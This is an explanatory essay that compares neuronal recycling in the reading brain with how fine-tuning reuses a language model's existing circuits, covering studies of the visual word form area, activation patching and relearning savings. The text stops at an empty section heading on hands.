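# Fine-tuning and neuronal recycling: how language models and brains build new skills from old circuits

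## Background: neuronal recycling and fine-tuning

Neuronal recycling is the hypothesis that people learn skills too recent for the brain to have evolved for them, such as reading and arithmetic, by partly converting brain circuits that already served a similar function. Fine-tuning is a stage in making an AI language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Engineers take a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of general text and train it further on something narrower, such as answering questions or writing code. In both cases, a system that already has a lot of structure learns something new, and researchers in both fields want to know how much of the old structure the new skill uses.

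### The puzzle of reading

In people who can read, written words activate a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere, toward the back, which neuroscientists call the visual word form area (VWFA). In *Putting neurons in culture*, a series of lectures, the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene says that its position is the same across individuals and cultures to within a centimetre. This is surprising because writing is only about 5,000 years old. As Ventura (2014) points out in *Let's face it*, that is too short a time for a brain system devoted to written words to have evolved. Without such a system, one might expect the region's position to vary from person to person, depending on the script, the teacher and chance. Dehaene calls this the "paradox of reading".

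Writing is too recent for evolution to have built a brain area for reading. Yet the reading area is in much the same place from one reader to the next, and there would be no reason for this if every part of the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain) could learn anything equally well.

### What Dehaene and Cohen proposed

In their 2007 answer, Dehaene and the neurologist Laurent Cohen argued that the cortex has a good deal of organisation before any schooling starts. *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) explains that inherited wiring, such as the fibres that bring visual signals to the back of the brain, fixes where the sensory maps go. This fixed layout leaves circuits some room to change with experience, called a margin of plasticity, and people can learn a cultural skill only if it fits within that margin.

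The circuit where a new skill fits is called its neuronal niche. *A cultural side effect*, a study of how learning to read affects object recognition, gives the 2007 wording, in which the circuit must be "sufficiently close to the required function and sufficiently plastic" to devote a significant share of its resources to the new use. A circuit that meets only one of these conditions is no help.

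The old organisation also persists after learning. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, a study of monkeys with no training in letters, uses the term "recycling" only when some of the original function survives and the older circuitry constrains what the brain can most easily learn. This restriction is useful because some learning may simply overwrite disused functions, which would be plasticity without recycling.

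Even in the best-studied case of neuronal recycling, researchers started out with only a rough idea of what the older function was. When the journalist Gareth Cook, in *Your Brain on Books*, asked Dehaene what the word area did before writing existed, he replied that "we don't really know". He said that the surrounding cortex recognises objects, faces and scenes whatever the angle or the light. He also suspected, reasonably, that letters developed from shapes to which this cortex already responded, such as the Y of a forking branch.

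### Four predictions

If a skill can only develop where a suitable circuit exists, and people share the layout of their cortex, the skill should be in the same place in everyone. Dehaene told Cook that reading is in the same place in readers of Chinese, Hebrew and English, and in children who learned by phonics or by recognizing whole words. For arithmetic, the place is the intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe whose neurons respond to quantity.

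If neuronal recycling is right, cultures should also vary less than they seem free to. Dehaene argues that writing systems evolved to suit the brain, because the brain did not evolve for reading. In his lectures, he says that all scripts put dense, high-contrast strokes at the centre of gaze, build characters from a small stock of basic shapes, and treat a character's absolute size and position as irrelevant. Readers can disregard size and position because the visual system already recognises objects this way, such as a dog that may be near or far, left or right.

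*Dehaene's First Law* (Edge) ties the difficulty of learning a new concept or technique directly to the distance between the older function and the new one. When the two are very close, the old circuit produces a fast, unconscious answer, which Dehaene thinks is what intuition is. He gave Cook the example of complex numbers, which people thought were impossible to understand until a mathematician described them as a plane. The law's weakness is that it includes no way to measure distance. Without one, it is tempting to call a skill distant because children find it hard, which would make the law true by definition.

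Finally, recycling should cause some loss of the older function. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* treats this loss as central to the theory's account of literacy, in which words compete with faces and objects for the same cortical territory. But in *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, Ciccione and Dehaene (2026) say that people often misread recycling as requiring partial or total replacement of the older function. As a counterexample, they cite the masks that distort the human face, which nearly every culture makes. People probably perceive these with their existing face circuit, which needs little retuning. On this account, loss should appear only where the new use requires the circuit to respond differently from before. This amendment is sensible, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because a finding of no loss can now be explained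 as recycling that required little retuning.

### Can the hypothesis be wrong?

An anonymous referee of the 2026 paper raised a related concern, suggesting that for the concept to be useful, it should be possible to point to a cultural invention that does not depend on recycling. Ciccione and Dehaene disagreed, replying that every cultural invention goes beyond what evolution supplied and so must encroach on circuits that had other uses. For them, the testable claims are about limits on how much people and cultures can differ in the way they acquire an invention and in the brain areas they use for it. On this view, showing that a skill uses older cortex is hardly a finding, but more specific claims can turn out false, such as which older function the skill depends on and what traces that function leaves.

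Their own experiment gives an example of such a trace. Twenty adults with backgrounds in science or engineering judged whether scatterplots sloped up or down while in a brain scanner. In other blocks, they judged whether the same kind of display held more triangles or more diamonds. They also saw pictures of objects such as forks and wrenches, and judged either the object's tilt or whether it belonged in a kitchen. Judging a graph's trend engaged an area on the right side of the brain that is also involved in judging an object's tilt, as one would expect if people perceive a cloud of dots as a single tilted object.

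Earlier behavioural work points the same way. The dots in these scatterplots have random error only in their vertical position, so the correct line $y = a + bx$ is the one that minimises the squared vertical distances,

$$\sum_i (y_i - a - b x_i)^2 .$$

People instead pick the long axis of the cloud, which minimises the squared perpendicular distances,

$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i - a - b x_i)^2}{1 + b^2},$$

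and comes out steeper. A general-purpose learner would have little reason to make that particular mistake. A circuit for finding the axis of an object would make it every time. Ciccione and Dehaene call their support for recycling tentative all the same: activity in the shared area did not rise with participants' skill at reading graphs, although the participants differed too little in mathematical training for that to be much of a test.

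Researchers also dispute the more basic premise that a new function must be close to an old one. *Neuroplasticity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists as an open question whether cortex can support functions it did not evolve for. Some researchers think the visual cortex of blind people changes its function entirely, from low-level vision to language. Others think it performs the same computation as before, but on input from another sense. If the function does change entirely, closeness matters less than Dehaene and Cohen supposed, at least in a brain deprived of its usual input.

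Recycling is easy to confuse with the massive redeployment hypothesis in *Neural reuse* (Anderson, 2010). Recycling happens within one lifetime, through learning, whereas redeployment happens over many generations, as natural selection puts existing circuits to further uses because that often takes fewer resources than growing new ones. Redeployment also need not alter the circuits much, since connecting old circuits in a new pattern can produce a new function.

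### How a language model learns

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word (a token). In pretraining, engineers run the network over trillions of tokens of general text. For each token $x_t$ they compute

$$-\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the network gave the true next token a low probability. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction makes this quantity smaller. Nobody programs in grammar, geography or addition. Mechanisms for them form because they improve the predictions.

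The network at the end of pretraining is called the base model. It continues text, which isn't always useful. Given a question, for example, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

Fine-tuning further adjusts the base model's weights, usually with far less data than pretraining. Engineers may train the network to imitate good answers, or train it on preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one labeled. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the network generates attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

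Most language models are stacks of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token, so a later layer can build on an earlier one's contribution or cancel it. Layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from them in those proportions. After "Anna thanked Ben, and Ben thanked", a head might put most of its weight on "Anna", making that name the most likely next word. Layers also contain artificial neurons, which work on one position at a time and each respond to certain patterns. A component is any such part that researchers can examine separately, and a circuit is the set of components and connections that causes a given behaviour.

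The word "causally" needs a test behind it, and the standard one is activation patching. Take two prompts that differ in one detail, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of". Run the network on both and record the output of every component. Then run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's output with the value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the prediction swings from Rome toward Paris, that component carries information on which the answer depends. With $d$ for the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", researchers can express the swing as

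$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{Colosseum}}}{d_{\text{Eiffel}} - d_{\text{Colosseum}}},$$

so that 0 means no change and 1 means a complete switch. A zero does not prove that the component is idle, because another one may do the same thing and cover for it.

Patching also works between a base model and its fine-tuned version. The two have the same layout, so researchers can copy a component's output from one into the other. Neuroscientists can't do the same between a child's brain before first grade and that brain afterward.

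Researchers can use these tools to distinguish several kinds of change. Gating changes when or how strongly existing components act, but not the components themselves. Rewiring changes which components, or which connections between them, produce a behaviour. A wrapper is a small learned change that leaves a capability intact but alters whether it shows in the output.

### Install, suppress, mask, erase

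When a fine-tuned model gains or loses a behaviour, a user cannot tell from its output alone what changed inside. For example, if a base model can add three-digit numbers but its fine-tuned version gives wrong sums, the addition circuit may be weak, blocked or gone. The terms below distinguish these cases, as well as the case of a behaviour that really is new.

| Term | What fine-tuning does | Observation that identifies it |
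|---|---|---|
| Install | Gives the network a behaviour that no tested prompt or light intervention drew from its base model | The base model fails across a wide search; the fine-tuned model succeeds |
| Suppress | Weakens a mechanism, so that its behaviour becomes rare across inputs, while the mechanism remains | The mechanism's components respond faintly even when the task needs them; amplifying them restores the behaviour |
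| Mask | Leaves a mechanism running and blocks its effect on the output, often only in some contexts | The components respond about as strongly as in the base model; removing the block, or changing the context, restores the behaviour |
| Erase | Removes a mechanism so completely that relearning takes as long as it would for a network that never had it | Retraining shows no savings |

Savings on relearning is an old measure. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, used it on himself in the 1880s: he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and timed how much faster he learned them again. For a network,

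$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{relearn}}}{T_{\text{first}}},$$

where $T$ is the amount of training needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a network that never had the skill needs 1,000 training steps and the fine-tuned one needs 50, the savings are 95 percent, and something of the skill was still there. The difficulty is in finding the comparison network. It should match the fine-tuned model in everything except the skill, which strictly means pretraining a second model on text without any trace of it, and that is expensive. A weaker comparison network learns slowly for all sorts of reasons and makes savings look larger than they are.

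"Install" has a different problem, because the term applies only if light interventions can't draw the behaviour out of the base model. These might include putting a few worked examples in the prompt or slightly changing the network's internal activity during a run. If a better prompt later produces the behaviour in the base model, then fine-tuning didn't install it and only made it easier to get. Any claim of installation is therefore provisional, and its strength depends on how thoroughly someone searched for such an intervention.

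### Pairing the two cases

The comparison pairs evolved cortex with the base model, and schooling with fine-tuning. A neuronal niche corresponds to a set of components whose existing function is close to the new behaviour. This comparison is a hypothesis to be tested, inferred from two separate literatures. The most direct link between them is work in which researchers retrained an image-recognition network to read.

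Three of the four predictions carry over fairly directly to fine-tuning. If engineers fine-tune the same base model several times for the same behaviour, using different examples in a different order, the same components should come to implement it each time. Behaviours close to something the base model already does should need less training than distant ones. Unlike in the brain, researchers can measure the base model's mechanisms before training begins, which could avoid the circularity in Dehaene's law. Older capabilities that share the converted components should get worse, at least where the new behaviour requires those components to respond differently.

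The prediction about cultural variety applies poorly to fine-tuning. Over thousands of years, shapes that readers struggled with could drop out of scripts. Fine-tuning datasets have not gone through this kind of selection, so they may require a skill for which the base model has no suitable circuits.

Brains and models also differ in that genes determine much of the cortex's layout, whereas a base model learns nearly all its mechanisms in pretraining, through much the same procedure as fine-tuning. In addition, a child learning to read keeps seeing faces, which exercises the older function, while a model may process only new material throughout fine-tuning. For that reason alone, one might expect the model to lose more of its older abilities.

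The referee's objection also applies to networks, perhaps more strongly. Gradient descent starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps, so some reuse is almost guaranteed and finding it doesn't show much. Better evidence would come from testing where recycling could fail, such as whether fine-tuning can quickly install a behaviour far from anything in the base model, or heavily convert a circuit without damaging its older function.

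## How reading finds its place in visual cortex

Group averages make the position of the visual word form area look more exact than it is. *The reading brain* (Ghuman, Fiez and Boring, 2026) reproduces a map of 19 people's brains in which no single point of cortex responded more to written characters than to pictures in more than about half of them. Dehaene's figure of a centimetre can still be right, because a small region that shifts by several millimetres from person to person will often not include a given point. Responses also vary within the area, with cortex toward the back responding to letters and groups of letters, and cortex further forward responding to whole words. The question is therefore why reading settles in this general region, and why on the left.

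Visual signals reach the cortex at the back of the head. Those that serve recognition then travel forward along the underside of the brain, through a series of areas called the ventral visual pathway. Early areas respond to edges in small patches of the visual field. Later ones combine the edges into more complex shapes and cover larger patches. To read, a brain has to see enough detail to tell apart shapes that differ by a single stroke, such as E and F, and recognize a word as the same in a headline and a footnote. It then has to pass the result to regions that handle speech and meaning.

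Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, suggest that one place in the cortex is best suited to recognising written words because it combines sensitivity to line junctions, high-resolution vision at the centre of gaze, and existing connections to language areas. Each of these constraints excludes some of the cortex, but none seems to be enough alone to identify the best place.

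### Shapes, sizes and positions

Line junctions are the points where strokes meet, as in T, L and Y. They are useful for recognising objects because they remain identifiable when the viewpoint changes. An L-shaped corner of a box is still a corner when the box turns, and a T often marks where one object's edge disappears behind another. A visual system that is good at recognising objects is therefore likely to be good at detecting junctions before it is exposed to any letters.

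Researchers can't implant hundreds of electrodes in children who are about to learn to read, so the most direct evidence that suitable features exist before reading comes from macaques. In *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues recorded from 510 sites in inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral pathway in monkeys, and from 277 sites in V4, the area that supplies most of its input. The monkeys saw 308 four-letter English words and 308 nonwords, and were rewarded only for keeping their eyes still.

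The researchers then tried to sort words from nonwords using a linear decoder, which computes a weighted sum of the responses,

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the response at site $i$, and labels the string a word if $s$ is above zero. They fitted the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ on 90 percent of the strings and tested the decoder on the rest. A decoder this simple can't work out new visual features for itself, so if it succeeds, the useful information was already there in a form that a later brain area could easily pick up.

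The decoder was right 76 percent of the time with inferior temporal cortex and 57 percent with V4, where guessing would give 50. Six baboons that another group had trained on the task had a median accuracy of 72 percent. About 250 inferior temporal sites were enough to match them, so the smaller number of V4 sites can't explain V4's poor result. The decoder also did worse on the same kinds of strings as the baboons. With inferior temporal cortex, its pattern of performance correlated at 0.64 with theirs, close to the 0.67 typical between one baboon and the others. With V4, the correlation was 0.11.

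Rajalingham and colleagues also tested tolerance to changes in size and case, using five versions of 80 of the strings. Across all the versions, the decoder again identified particular letters and pairs of letters well from responses in inferior temporal cortex, but not from those in V4.

A decoder in this experiment could partly separate words from nonwords by letter content alone, because all the nonwords had one vowel and three consonants, while plenty of four-letter English words have two vowels. More important for the question of location, the monkeys had nothing like a word area. No site strongly preferred words or nonwords, and the tenth of sites with a weak preference did not cluster together. Features good enough for recognizing letters seem to be spread widely over this cortex. That explains why reading would use the late part of the pathway rather than V4, but not where in that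 large region it would be located.

These features probably don't depend on anything specific to letters, either. Artificial networks that model the ventral pathway passed the same tests. Park and Fine (2024), in *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, cite related work in which features that such networks learned from a range of object categories predicted the perceived similarity of letters better than features learned from letters alone.

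### The centre of gaze

Only the fovea, the small central part of the retina, resolves fine print, so readers have to look straight at words. The distinction between central and peripheral vision persists throughout the ventral pathway. As Ghuman and colleagues explain, the outer side of ventral visual cortex mostly receives input from the centre of gaze, and the inner side from the periphery. Words and faces, which people look at directly, activate the outer side, while scenes, which fill the visual field, activate the inner side. Monkeys have a similar arrangement. In *Retinotopic Organization of Scene Areas in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Arcaro and Livingstone (2017) found that the regions that prefer scenes contain maps of the visual periphery.

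The need for fine central vision narrows the possible locations to a strip of cortex on each side of the brain, but both strips also contain regions that respond to faces. It doesn't explain why the regions for words develop beside the face regions instead of overlapping them, or why they tend to be on the left.

### Connections that exist before reading

Language relies mainly on the left hemisphere in most people, so connections to language areas are the obvious candidate for the remaining constraint. But strong connections in an adult reader could be a result of reading. To show that the connections help determine the site, researchers have to find them in people who can't yet read.

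Ghuman and colleagues describe a study in which Saygin and colleagues (2016) traced fibre connections in five-year-olds, using MRI that measures how water diffuses through the brain. Before the children could read, the region that would become the word area already had stronger connections to several language regions in the left hemisphere than the neighbouring face-selective cortex did.

Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, looked even earlier, at babies within a week of birth. They measured functional connectivity, or how closely the activity of two regions rises and falls together at rest. Language regions had stronger connectivity with the place where the word area normally develops than with neighbouring visual regions, including ones that also favour the centre of gaze. The comparison with those regions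 is useful because it holds the preference for central vision roughly constant. Its weakness is that newborns have no word area, so the researchers had to use a likely location, and the true one varies between people.

Some of this wiring develops later. *Connectivity of the Human Number Form Area* reports that connectivity between the word area and Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe, emerged at about age six and kept growing until 20, the oldest age in the sample. The word area's connectivity with language regions in the temporal and parietal lobes did not change over the same years. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* reports no link between the word area and the inferior frontal gyrus, where Broca's area lies, in children in their first months of school. These results are hard to reconcile with the newborn data, in which the frontal regions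 were already part of the pattern. Perhaps links to nearby speech regions guide where the word area forms, and practice at reading builds most of the link to the frontal lobe.

Dehaene and Cohen defined a neuronal niche by how close its function is to the new one. For reading, the best evidence about location concerns what the cortex connects to. A region's inputs and outputs limit what it can usefully do, but regions with similar functions can still have different connections. The same could be true in a language model, where two components may respond to the same pattern while only one sends its output somewhere the new behaviour can use it.

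### The word area appears

Dehaene-Lambertz and her colleagues tracked how the area developed in each of ten French six-year-olds. Earlier studies had mostly compared groups of readers and non-readers, and averaging across a group can make neighbouring regions seem to overlap when they don't. The researchers scanned each child six times, about every two months, from the end of kindergarten to the end of the first school year. Eight children came back for a seventh scan a year later.

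At the first scan, the children could read zero to seven words a minute. By the end of the first year they averaged 33 (range 16 to 54), and a year later they averaged 59. In the scanner, they saw short runs of words, numbers, everyday objects (which the researchers labelled tools), houses, faces and bodies, and pressed a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared. Nobody asked them to read, so a response to words couldn't come from a task that only the better readers could do.

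In the first two scans, words produced no more activity than other pictures in any of the regions that later preferred them. A preference for words became significant in frontal and temporal regions at the third scan, about two months after school started, and in the word area at the fourth, about two months later. With ten children, reaching significance one scan earlier is weak evidence of which region changed first, so these results don't establish that language regions respond to print first and then train the word area.

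By the final scans, eight of the ten children had a significant cluster at or near the usual location. A ninth child's cluster fell just short of significance, and the tenth, the second-worst reader in the group, had only a tiny peak there.

Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues identified the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue, the units of an MRI image) that responded most to words in the last scans, then checked what the same voxels had responded to in the earlier ones. Before the children could read, these voxels responded slightly more to tools than to other categories. They were close to the voxels that responded to faces, but distinct from them. The researchers concluded that reading moves into "weakly specified cortex".

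This changes the theory. In the original version, a site is suitable because its existing function is close to reading. Here it is suitable at least partly because no other function was firmly established there. Tools such as spoons and scissors share edges and junctions with letters, so the weak response to tools might be the older function the theory requires. But any visual cortex that hasn't specialised yet might also respond this way.

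All ten children were in school, which changes many things besides reading. *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) separated the effects of reading from those of schooling by scanning 63 adults in Portugal and Brazil. Ten were illiterate, 31 had learned to read at school as children, and 22 were "ex-illiterates" who had never attended school but had learned to read as adults.

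The better people read, the more strongly the site of the word area responded to written sentences. This held across the whole sample and among the 32 adults who had not been to school, so learning to read in adulthood is enough to produce the change. The ex-illiterates, who mostly read slowly, also used visual regions in both hemispheres and parts of the right parietal lobe more than the schooled readers did. Dehaene and colleagues compare them with young children, whose reading network starts broad and narrows as they improve.

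Group differences like these could arise if illiterate people responded to words as strongly as readers do, but in places that varied more from person to person. Learning to read would then make the location more consistent without creating a new response. To check, Dehaene and colleagues found the point in each person's brain, within 10 millimetres of the group's peak, that responded most to written sentences compared with checkerboards. At these points, the response to letter strings still rose with reading performance, which accounted for 46.5 percent of the variation between people. Searching within 20 or 40 millimetres gave similar results. The point's average distance left of the brain's midline differed only slightly between groups, from 48 millimetres in illiterate people to 46 in ex-illiterates and 44 in those who learned as children.

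The researchers also found strong responses to faces and tools at the word area's peak. Whether those responses shrink as people learn to read is a separate question from why the area comes to respond to words.

### Whether scripts fit the eye

The theorist Mark Changizi has a more specific version of Dehaene's claim that writing systems evolved to suit the brain. His slides from a talk, *Natural Scene Statistics and the Structure of Visual Signs Over Human History* (2004), propose that strokes in writing should meet in the same ways as contours, the outlines and edges in a scene, meet in nature, because the visual system handles those arrangements well.

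Changizi and three colleagues at Caltech published the test in 2006. According to ScienceBlog's *Why are letters shaped the way that they are*, they analysed a hundred writing systems, along with Chinese characters and signs that are not part of any language. The three kinds of sign had similar shape structures, which correlated highly with those in natural scenes.

Caltech's *Letters and Symbols Originated Across Cultures to Mimic Natural Scenes, Study Says* describes how Changizi's group examined whether scribes had simply kept the shapes that were easiest to write. The shapes of company logos, which only have to be recognised, correlated highly with natural scenes, but those of shorthand, which has to be fast to write, did not. Changizi concluded that letter shapes are "for the eye." The shorthand comparison is the most convincing part of the work, because it shows that a usable set of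 strokes doesn't have to look like nature.

A correlation across finished scripts is only indirect evidence of how they developed. Many alphabets descend from a few ancestors, so a hundred writing systems are far fewer than a hundred independent cases. The correlation also doesn't show that people abandoned shapes that were hard to see. The evidence would be stronger if a script's match with natural scenes improved over its history, or if beginners learned well-matched scripts faster than badly matched ones with the same number of strokes.

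Ghuman and colleagues raise a different problem for the idea that letter shapes explain the location of the word area. The area also responds when deaf people read sign language or fingerspelling, and when blind people read braille. After training, it responds to invented scripts whose letters are pictures of faces or houses. If the same patch of cortex can learn to handle inputs as different as pictures of houses and raised dots, a preference for line junctions is unlikely to explain the area's location.

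However, adults who learn a script made of houses can usually read an ordinary one already, so they may be reading the new script with a word area that letters helped establish. And Changizi's hypothesis is about which scripts survive, which could depend on how fast people learn them even if every script ended up in the same brain area.

A study of bilingual readers cited by Park and Fine hints that the script does matter on a small scale. Readers of English and French used almost exactly the same cortex for both languages. In readers of English and Chinese, Chinese characters had their own patches, inside regions that were also strongly selective for faces. Park and Fine suggest this is because recognizing characters, like recognizing faces, depends on their overall configuration.

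But Chinese also differs from English in how writing relates to speech. Ghuman and colleagues suggest that readers of Chinese rely more on direct links from whole characters to meanings. Korean could help separate these explanations, since its letters spell out sounds but form compact square blocks. The patches for Korean should be near those for Chinese if configuration matters more, and should overlap with those for English if the relation to speech matters more.

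### Older circuits for speech and naming

Ghuman and colleagues' own explanation of the site starts with the two kinds of conversion that reading requires. An English reader can pronounce "lerm" without having seen it before, by converting letters into sounds according to regular patterns. "Yacht" doesn't follow those patterns, so the reader has to know which spoken word goes with the whole string.

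People made both kinds of conversion long before writing. They lip-read using the fairly regular correspondence between mouth shapes and syllables, and they learned the names of objects and people, which are arbitrary, like the pronunciation of "yacht". On this account, the word area lies where the pathways for these two older conversions diverge, and reading settles there because it needs both. The general principle is called "compatibility of transformations". What the cortex at the site computes locally matters much less on this account, since it appears able to learn almost any visual code.

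Some of their evidence comes from problems that occur together. People with phonological dyslexia, who have trouble reading made-up words like "lerm", also tend to be poor at lip-reading. Surface dyslexia, in which people pronounce "yacht" as it is spelled, often occurs with difficulty naming things. One of two stroke patients described in 1986 had damage on the left side of the brain, which impaired reading and lip-reading but not face recognition. The other had damage on the right side, which impaired face recognition but not lip-reading.

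Electrical stimulation during treatment for epilepsy gives more direct evidence. Stimulating the word area disrupts reading but not the naming of objects or faces. Stimulation further forward and toward the midline disrupts both reading and naming, as one would expect if reading joins an older naming pathway there. These results also count against the view that the word area analyses the shapes of all nameable things and favours words only because of signals from language regions. If that were right, stimulating the area should also disrupt the naming of objects.

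The lip-reading half of the proposal is much less certain. Ghuman and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone has tested whether the word area helps to distinguish mouth shapes. Poor lip-reading in dyslexia could also come from a weak grasp of speech sounds, which would impair both reading and lip-reading even if the two shared no visual circuit.

They describe their model as broadly consistent with recycling, and the two accounts have become more similar since a later version of recycling included long-range connections. They emphasise that recycling requires reading to displace the older function, whereas their model allows both functions to coexist. Ciccione and Dehaene now call that requirement a misreading, so the contrast holds only for the stricter version of recycling.

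Even so, researchers could test both the displacement and the lip-reading claim in one experiment by scanning children's responses to mouth shapes at the future word area before they start school and again once they read well. A response that faded as reading improved would favour strict recycling, while one that persisted would favour Ghuman and colleagues. Their view would also gain support if stimulating the area in adult readers weakened the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable a listener hears. No response at either age would cast serious doubt on their account of the sound-based pathway.

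### Maps without an older function

Michael Arcaro and Margaret Livingstone go further and doubt that specialised regions of visual cortex need to start out with functions of their own. In *On the relationship between maps and domains in inferotemporal cortex* (2021), they propose that this cortex has a general-purpose architecture that evolved to adapt to whatever an animal encounters in its lifetime. It starts with topographic maps, in which neighbouring points in the cortex represent neighbouring points in the visual field. Specialised regions, including those for faces and words, would then develop according to what the individual sees and where in the visual field it usually appears.

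The early structure they need seems to exist. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* includes brain-scan evidence that newborns' visual areas already form an ordered hierarchy. Rajalingham's monkeys also fit the idea, since their cortex had the right features but no cluster of sites for words. *Novel domain formation reveals proto-architecture in inferotemporal cortex* (Srihasam, Vincent and Livingstone, 2014) adds that regions for categories learned through culture or training, such as text, are in consistent places in most humans and monkeys. Monkeys have no language, so a learned category can evidently occupy a consistent place without connections to a language network.

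Human reading is harder to explain with maps alone. Both hemispheres have cortex for central vision, yet words activate the left more strongly. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring regions differ in connectivity even when they share a bias toward the centre of gaze. Ghuman and colleagues object that it is unclear which low-level visual property print, sign language and braille could share. Adding language connections to the maps would explain much of this without assuming that the site had an older function, and this combined account seems to be the most serious alternative to neuronal recycling.

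To distinguish recycling from an explanation based only on maps and connections, researchers would need to compare two patches of cortex that had similar access to central vision and similar connections to language, but responded differently before reading began. If recycling is right, the patch with the more letter-like response should take on words more readily. If the earlier response makes no difference, maps and connections are enough to explain where reading develops. Nobody in these studies has made that comparison. The ten French children's weak response to tools doesn't settle the question, because we don't know whether that response helped the cortex take on words.

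### Blind readers and flexible cortex

Hauptman, Liu and Bedny (2024), in *Built to Adapt*, accept recycling as one way people learn cultural skills and consider reading the best example of it. But they argue that it understates how much the function of cortex can change. In their account, flexible specialisation, a patch of young cortex is "pluripotent", meaning it can take on many kinds of function, including some with no resemblance to the one it evolved for. Its connections largely determine which function it takes on, and it can then become highly specialised.

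Their main evidence comes from people who were born blind. Visual cortex in these people responds during language, mathematics and memory tasks, and its activity varies with the grammatical complexity of sentences. It also contributes to performance, since blind participants make mistakes reading braille and thinking of verbs when researchers disrupt it with magnetic pulses through the skull.

The evidence from braille reading itself is more mixed. In a study of eight blind readers that Ghuman and colleagues reproduce, activity peaked in nearly the same place as in sighted people reading print. Park and Fine take such findings as support for recycling, since the area seems to keep its purpose while its input changes from vision to touch. Hauptman and colleagues point instead to a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which suggests that people born blind process braille along a different route,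 from the cortex for touch back through parietal cortex into early visual areas. Activity at the usual site may therefore be only one part of a quite different network.

Activity in the word area therefore doesn't show what the area is doing. A cleaner test would have blind participants read braille and also listen to sentences of varying grammatical complexity. Recycling predicts that the area should respond mainly to properties of the written form, such as whether a string of braille letters follows spelling rules. If it responds just as strongly to the grammar of spoken sentences, its function has changed in the way that flexible specialisation allows.

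Visual cortex does seem to change function in some cases. Park and Fine reply that even the earliest visual area in sighted animals carries information about familiarity, sequences and what is likely to come next, and they suggest that language or memory might recycle these more abstract roles. That may be true, but almost any new function resembles some older one if both are described abstractly enough, so the explanation could be circular in the same way as Dehaene's law unless someone names the older role first.

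Age may account for much of the disagreement. Visual cortex changes most in people born blind and less in those who lost their sight as adults. Children usually learn to read at about six, after years of seeing, and Hauptman and colleagues themselves expect literacy to change local circuits much less than blindness from birth does. Both accounts could therefore be right, flexible specialisation for infants and recycling for schoolchildren. A fine-tuned model is more like the schoolchildren, because it also starts its new training with most of its mechanisms already formed.

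## What learning to read costs older visual functions

By the time children start school, parts of their visual cortex already respond most strongly to faces, hands or objects. If reading takes over some of this cortex, it may disrupt an older function, and researchers have used the word "competition" for several possible effects. A patch of cortex may come to respond less to faces. The response to faces may instead grow elsewhere, such as in the other hemisphere. Or people may get worse at recognising faces. None of these implies the others, since recognition can stay just as good if other cortex takes over, and it can get worse without any change in a scan of average activity.

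### Faces

Face perception is the most obvious function that learning to read might impair, because the regions that respond most to faces are next to the word area. When Dehaene and colleagues compared adults in Portugal and Brazil who differed in literacy, the word area responded less to faces in the better readers. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* notes that it also responded less to checkerboards, so the drop may not have been specific to faces. The response to faces was stronger in the matching region of the right hemisphere, which is evidence that some of it moved there. Dehaene's group speculated that face perception might suffer too, but brain scans alone couldn't show that.

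In most adults, the right hemisphere responds more strongly to faces than the left. Some researchers think this is because learning to read displaces face processing from the left hemisphere. Rossion and Lochy (2021), in *Is human face recognition lateralized to the right*, reviewed studies of infants, children, and literate and illiterate adults, and found little support for this idea. The right-sided preference appears within a few months of birth, years before children learn to read. Reading could still strengthen the preference, but they found no consistent evidence that it does.

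A later study in India also contradicts the smaller response. The researchers scanned about 90 people from two villages near Lucknow, and those who couldn't read took a six-month course in Hindi, according to Research Matters' *Learning to read has added benefits to the brain, study finds*. Cosmos' *Learning to read may enhance brain's visual responses* puts the number of completely illiterate adults at 29, nearly three times as many as in the earlier study. *Learning to read recycles visual cortical networks without destruction* (Hervais-Adelman, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) found no weaker response to faces, houses or tools in better readers, and found that the areas for these categories hadn't moved or shrunk.

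Letters and faces also produced more similar patterns of activity in readers than in non-readers, especially on the left. If words had taken over the areas that respond to faces, the patterns should have become less similar. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, Falk Huettig, one of the researchers, describes the word area as "overlaid" on its neighbours. But each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so some of them could have switched from faces to words without the scans showing it.

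Whether words and faces compete may depend on how much cortex is available. *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* cites evidence that they compete in the left hemisphere after surgeons have removed visual cortex on the right. When both hemispheres are intact, there may be enough cortex for words and faces.

### Hands

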